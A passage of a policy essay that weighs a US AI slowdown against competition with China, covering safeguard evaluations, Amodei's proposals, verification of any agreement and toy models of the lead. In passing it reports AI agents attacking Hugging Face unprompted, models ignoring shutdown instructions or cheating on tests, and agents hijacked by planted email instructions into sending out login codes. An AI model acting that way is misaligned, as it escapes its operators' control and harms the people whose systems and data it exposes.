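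Both replies have to address the charge, which Bessent made to Congress, that Chinese companies copy American models. The House report's third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American systems. If that's right, Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. They could keep copying during an American pause until they caught up, so a long pause could still end America's lead. But they would then have nothing better to copy, and to "pull away", as Bessent put it, they would have to make the next advances themselves, despite the weaknesses in capital, talent and chips that Mahmood described.

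## How were the same findings used to argue for restraint?

Few people who wanted American developers to hold back relied on tests of Chinese models. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, used Anthropic's bioweapons test to call for mandatory testing and an agreement with China. Anthropic quoted CAISI's jailbreak figures in its policy paper *2028* (2026), but mainly to argue for a longer American lead. When Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down in September 2026, his reasons concerned American models.

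### Spending a lead on safety

ChinaTalk's February 2025 interview with Amodei is famous for his remark about DeepSeek and bioweapons, but he spent much more of it on how America could make time for caution. He called a common objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, "absolutely correct". He thought that if the two countries were level, each would have every reason to keep pushing forward. But if America were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its models safe and still be in front. He wanted to create that lead through export controls on chips rather than by speeding up American development, which would leave less time for caution.

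Two years was also the largest lead he could imagine, and keeping it would mean stopping Chinese spies from stealing the best models. The idea that a lead would help with safety had appeared earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*: "Every month of lead will matter for safety too."

Nineteen months after the interview, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he wanted to start slowing down, and gave two reasons. AI had been getting much better at building the next generation of AI since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

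He proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Under the plan, China is a reason to limit the slowdown. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the condition that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes.

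That condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a dangerous ability is *X* months away at full speed, and American developers drop to a fraction *f* of full speed while China keeps its pace. Then

$$\frac{X}{f} - X = (1-f)\,\frac{X}{f}$$

Each month that developers add by slowing down before the ability arrives shortens the lead over China by a month. For example, if the ability is 12 months away and developers go at half speed, it arrives after 24 months, and China makes up 12 months of the lead.

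Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. CAISI had put DeepSeek's best model about 8 months behind, so by his own rule America couldn't take an extra year. Using a quarter of the lead, as in his 2025 example, would give it two extra months.

He proposed widening the lead through chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). According to *三大巨头，紧急刹车* (2026), from the Chinese finance column 功夫财经, he expected these measures to widen the lead significantly over three to five years. But the swarm he feared was 6 to 12 months away, so most of the extra lead would come too late for the danger that worried him most.

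The best reply is that a short delay may still be worthwhile. Amodei thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for safety research in a way 2023's models weren't, so two well-used months now could teach researchers more than a year would have then. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise concludes that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, despite the risk of losing ground to authoritarian governments. If China slowed down too, the condition would no longer be a constraint.

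### What Amodei and Anthropic wrote about Chinese safeguards

Amodei wrote that if Chinese developers pulled ahead, they would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (mainly losing control of AI systems). Even if they avoided those risks, he wrote, China could dominate democracies militarily. Shultz objects that Amodei gave no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about these risks, and that American companies aren't preventing them very carefully.

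The second objection is hard to answer, since the swarm in Amodei's own essay came from OpenAI. Refusal scores don't help his case much, because a model can refuse every dangerous request and still ignore instructions to shut down. The shutdown tests by Fangcun and Concordia are more relevant. They give some support to his worry about DeepSeek, but they don't show that American developers would do better, and the two worst models in Gray Swan's cheating test were American.

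Anthropic made more use of the evaluations in *2028*, four months before the essay. It put CAISI's 94% and 8% figures next to an April assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did. It added that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety results. It argued that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, so America should try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

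The figures are decent evidence that Chinese safeguards were weak, but not that a close race was the cause. DeepSeek was behind OpenAI when it released R1, which was poor at refusing harmful requests, so being behind evidently doesn't make a developer careful. A longer American lead therefore might not improve Chinese safeguards. The argument is stronger for the leading company, which could test for two more months without losing its lead.

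The 功夫财经 column summed up Amodei's position as "I can slow down, but first I have to leave you far behind", and doubted that anyone would give up the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed to set the pace. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous.

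Sacks has a point, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one. A law avoids this problem within the United States because it applies to all American companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law answers Karpf better than a promise would because it would also restrict Anthropic, but it wouldn't restrict anyone in China.

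### Safeguards as a selling point

Howard Lutnick argued for buying American AI partly on the grounds that DeepSeek's security was poor. American developers would undermine that argument if they let their own defences weaken.

Amodei believes that companies can spread good practices by competing over safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He thinks customers sometimes have the same effect.

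The weakness of the argument is that customers pay mainly for safeguards that protect them. Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 emails a year, and ten of them contain planted instructions to send out login codes. At the rates in Ticong's account of CAISI's 2025 test, a DeepSeek agent would try to send the codes in 3.7 of those cases on average, and an American one in 0.4. If each leak costs $50,000, the American agent saves the company about $165,000 a year. (The number of attacks and the cost are invented.)

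The jailbreak figures aren't part of that calculation, so commercial pressure gives developers a good reason to test for hijacking but a much weaker reason to train models to refuse harmful requests. A large customer, such as a government, can partly correct this by buying only models that refuse such requests.

American developers also can't count on keeping their advantage in resisting hijacking. None of CAISI's public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so a bank worried about hijacking may soon find a Chinese agent that is good enough. That is a reason for developers to keep improving their defences, but not to train stronger models more slowly, since a company can do both at the same time.

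### An agreement with China

A model with weak safeguards can endanger people who never use it. Neither American models' refusals nor China's rules stop anyone from downloading a model from the other country. Adler concludes that "winning the AI race" is the wrong goal for America, because reaching a dangerous ability first doesn't prevent China from reaching it soon afterwards. He wants "mutual containment", in which both countries agree on how to develop AI and which abilities it may have. He thinks they share an interest in keeping bioweapons away from terrorists and notes that countries have negotiated bans on chemical weapons before.

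Amodei has moved some way towards this view. In the 2025 interview he was sceptical of agreements with Beijing, though he thought they might make things "10% safer" and that America should take that 10%. In a statement Anthropic published on open-weight models, he wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought this might be possible because China also benefits from preventing AI bioweapons.

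Chinese officials have also called for oversight, though not the kind Amodei proposes. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping supported strong regulation at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 23 September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for "a consensus-based global governance framework". On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay came out, Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry had said that China develops AI for good and firmly opposes attempts to smear it.

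China's own guidance covers many of the same dangers. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, lists loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks. The framework isn't law, and Chinese developers were still publishing very few safety results a year later.

Chinese state media reacted to Amodei with hostility. *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), in Beijing's official newspaper 北京日报, described his essay as a Cold War script. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarized Global Times coverage of the criticism. A week later, Chinese experts told Global Times that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop were trying to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow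 AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

The objection is partly fair, because Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to keep advanced chips from China. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined Xi giving Trump a blunter answer: if you're worried that your AI is spinning out of control, do something about it. That would be an argument for America to act without waiting for a treaty.

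### Could either side check an agreement?

According to 观察者网, Amodei insisted that any agreement include strict verification, because China would gain a geopolitical advantage if America sharply limited its AI and China broke the agreement. The size of this risk depends on what the two countries promise.

| Promise | How the other country could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train strong refusals into published models | Download the model and test it | Anyone can remove the refusals |
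| Don't publish weights with certain dangerous abilities | Test any model that appears online | A violation comes to light only after release |
| Slow the training of stronger models | Monitor chips and data centres | Both governments would have to allow intrusive inspections |

The evaluations are most useful for the second promise. CAISI didn't need Beijing's permission to test R1 or GLM-5.2, and Chinese institutes can test gpt-oss in the same way. If either country's developers published a model that scored above an agreed limit in virology or cyber attacks, the other would know within weeks. Neither country could recall the model, but the violation would be hard to hide. Such a deal wouldn't require anyone to count chips, though it would do nothing about secret military models.

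Chinese developers would give up more than American ones under this deal, because many of them win users abroad by publishing their weights. *America First*, a newsletter essay on why global cooperation might undermine a slowdown, notes that Chinese leaders have spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI. They might well see a publication limit as one of these. But Chinese developers may have less to give up than before. Anthropic wrote in *2028* that they seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models closed, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on its safeguards.

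It's also unclear whether a longer American lead would make an agreement more likely. Anthropic thinks America has the best chance of productive talks when it is far ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks a very large lead could make Beijing believe it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. He also complains that Amodei never says what counts as a lead, since one country can have the best model while the other has more factories using AI.

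Compliance rates can't settle this disagreement. The US and Chinese governments have at least taken a small first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei praised the White House for the hotline and said he still wanted export controls.

### Would China slow down if America did?

The charge that Chinese companies copy American models also supports an argument for restraint. In September 2026, ChinaTechNews summarised an analysis that compared America to a speedboat pulling a water skier, meaning that China would slow down if America did. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributed China's reliance on distillation to its limited computing power, about a tenth of America's.

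This argument relies more on capability evaluations than on safety tests, but weak safeguards make its conclusion more important. If China's open-weight models get their abilities from American ones, and most of them often fail to refuse harmful requests, then slowing progress at the American frontier would also slow the growth in what anyone can do with a poorly safeguarded model.

People who oppose restraint often start from the same premise. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants to end the copying, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. They object to the water-skier comparison because a company that copies its rivals can also do its own research, so it could overtake them, as a skier can't overtake the boat.

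A small model shows what the argument depends on. Let *g* be the gap between the two countries, in months of progress at America's present speed. American developers advance at speed *a*, Chinese developers would advance at speed *b* by their own research, and copying closes a share *k* of the gap each month:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = a - b - k\,g$$

The gap stops changing when it reaches

$$g^* = \frac{a-b}{k}$$

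At that point China is moving as fast as America. If America's present speed is 1, China could manage 0.4 alone, and the gap is steady at 8 months, then *k* is 0.075. The table shows where things would settle after a lasting American slowdown of 30%.

| Scenario (invented numbers) | American speed | Chinese speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8 |
| America slows by 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 |
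| America slows by 30% and halves the copying rate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 8 |

The analysis in ChinaTechNews and the people who warn about losing the lead could therefore both be right, because China would eventually slow as much as America did but would also be closer behind. About half of the change in the gap would happen in the first nine months. If America slowed to less than 0.4, China would catch up and then pull ahead.

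The last row is roughly Amodei's plan, which combines a slowdown with measures against distillation. On these numbers, the two policies work well together. Stopping the copying altogether would limit China to its own speed of 0.4.

Nobody knows the value of *b*. Anthropic's *2028* attributes China's closeness to talented researchers, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation, without estimating how much each contributes. In the 2025 interview, Amodei credited DeepSeek with "some important innovations", so *b* probably isn't close to zero. It could rise if China gets more chips or if its models become better at AI research. A mild slowdown would give some evidence of its value, because developers who depend heavily on copying would slow within months. A government that tried this would want to watch CAISI's estimates of the gap closely.

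### Preparing for unguarded models anyway

Adler's article starts with the fact that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model only four months after OpenAI previewed it. In May 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain bioweapons. Adler inferred that other developers would soon have equally capable models, and that some would take fewer precautions.

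He used DeepSeek as his example because its models are open-weight and the company is outside American jurisdiction. He cited Anthropic's finding that R1 had few if any guardrails, while acknowledging that Anthropic had an incentive to say so and that R1 wasn't yet very capable in biology. He used the evidence carefully, treating the R1 result as a warning about later models.

Adler accepted that getting the materials for a bioweapon might be harder than getting the knowledge, but he didn't think it was wise to assume that Anthropic was wrong about the danger.

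Adler responded to these findings by calling for legally mandated tests, perhaps with a minimum testing period, and for techniques to control dangerous models, along with the agreement with China. One could instead conclude that restraint is pointless. If an unguarded model will arrive whatever American companies do, they may as well go ahead, and society should spend its effort on defences such as better software security and screening of DNA orders.

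Whether slower development helps depends mostly on how closely China follows America. Suppose that a dangerous ability would reach a closed American model in 12 months and a freely downloadable Chinese model 8 months later, and that American developers delay by 6 months.

| Scenario (invented dates) | Closed American model | Downloadable model | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | month 12 | month 20 | 8 months |
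| Delay, and China slows by as much | month 18 | month 26 | 8 months |
| Delay, and China keeps its pace | month 18 | month 20 | 2 months |

If China slows too, everyone gets six more months to prepare. If it doesn't, the unguarded model still arrives on the same date, and defenders have much less time to work with a strong model before attackers get one. The prospect of unguarded copies therefore supports slower development only if Chinese progress depends on American progress.

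Testing the best closed model gives early warning of what anyone may be able to download several months later, but only if someone runs the test and publishes the result. Refusals and restricted access also remain useful as long as the closed model is ahead.

Defenders can do a lot with that time. *2028* reports that when Anthropic gave them a head start with Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic showed restraint by limiting who could use the model, without delaying its training.

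Unguarded models can also help defenders. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models* recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. Amodei doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers, and one investigation doesn't prove him wrong. The balance is probably worse for defenders in biology. Firefox's makers can send users a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, so an 8-month head start is worth much less there.
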